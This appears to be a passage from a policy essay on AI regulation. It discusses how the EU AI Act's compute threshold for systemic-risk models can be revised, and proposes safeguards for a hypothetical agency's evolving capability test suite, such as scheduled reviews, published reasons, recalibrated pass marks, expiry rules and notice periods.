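The AI Act lets the Commission change the compute threshold, and add benchmarks and other indicators, through a *delegated act*, which amends specified parts of a law faster than new legislation would. The Commission can also update the criteria for designating a model. Under the procedure in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*, it consults experts from the member states, adopts the act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. The act takes effect unless one of them objects within three months. activemind.legal's *Article 97* adds that the Commission's power to adopt these acts lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes it.

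The Commission does not appear to have used this power to change the threshold yet. The European Commission's *Article 51*, in the text as of 27 July 2026, still has the original figure of 10²⁵ operations. The Commission "shall" act "when necessary", so it has a duty to update the figure but broad discretion over when. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that a review of the threshold was on the Commission's list for the year, while work on the criteria for systemic risk had lower priority. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

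The threshold may be hard to revise partly because "outdated" could mean too low or too high. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, which suggests raising it if the law is meant for only the most advanced models. Bertuzzi also reported that France and Germany had pushed for an increase to ease the burden on local firms. But if algorithms improve threefold a year, a model that needed 10²⁵ operations in December 2023 needs about 4 × 10²³ in December 2026, which suggests lowering the threshold if the law is meant for a fixed level of danger. A power to revise the threshold is not much use unless the law makes clear whether it is meant for the most advanced models or for a fixed level of danger.

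### Keeping revision honest

An agency that can easily revise a test can also do so for bad reasons. Companies might persuade it to loosen the test before an expensive product launch, or it might tighten the test after a frightening incident that had little to do with coding. The episodes with the computer industry and with France and Germany suggest that pressure from companies is more constant. Companies can also fairly object to revisions made on short notice. Alder can't plan a year's research if it doesn't know which test its next system will face.

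**Scheduled reviews** would make changes more predictable. The agency could replace some tasks every three months and review the pass marks once a year, or earlier if somebody leaked the tasks or the best systems began to get nearly all of them right. Reviewing the tasks only once a year would probably be too slow, since time horizons grow tenfold in a year at the current rate. Weil and colleagues also recommend giving the agency enough resources, data and expert advice to carry out its reviews and make urgent updates between them.

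The agency could be required to **publish its reasons** before a change to the test takes effect, explaining how the change serves the statute's purpose, listing its meetings with companies, and answering objections. Courts could enforce this requirement, but mostly against changes that make the test stricter, because a company clearly has the right to challenge a rule that restricts it. It is harder to find anyone with legal standing to challenge a change that frees a company from restrictions. Notice to Congress or an independent auditor's report may therefore be the more important check on changes that loosen the test.

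To check whether a new suite changes how capable a system must be to pass, the agency could run several systems on both the old and new suites. If systems that score about 90% on the old suite score about 76% on the new one, the new pass mark should be 76%. If the agency left it at 90%, systems would have to be much better than before to count as superhuman coders, and the agency would have loosened the law while appearing to change only the tasks. With 200 new tasks, one system's score of 76% could be about six points too high or too low, so the agency would need to base the new pass mark on several systems that score close to it.

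This also works only while the old suite can still distinguish between systems. If they all score 99% on it, nobody can tell which new score corresponds to 90%. The agency therefore has to start building a replacement early, probably as soon as the current suite comes into use. It could replace 50 of the 200 tasks every quarter, so that each version shared 150 tasks with the next and the whole suite changed within a year.

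An expiry date would force the agency to act, since a test suite would lapse after, say, 18 months unless the agency renewed it. But if the legal duties lapsed too, Alder would have a strong reason to delay the replacement with lawsuits. The statute could instead provide that, once a suite expires, companies must report every new system that comes close to their previous best, and the government can't impose new restrictions based on the expired suite. Both the companies and the agency would then want a working test.

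A new suite should apply only to systems that a company starts using internally at least 60 days after the agency adopts the suite. That would give companies time to prepare and avoid the problem in the *Fox* case, where a regulator applied a new policy to old broadcasts. Time horizons would grow by nearly half during those 60 days, so the old suite should continue to apply until the period ends. If Alder is already under a restriction when the suite changes, the restriction should continue, but Alder should be able to ask for a prompt test on the new tasks.
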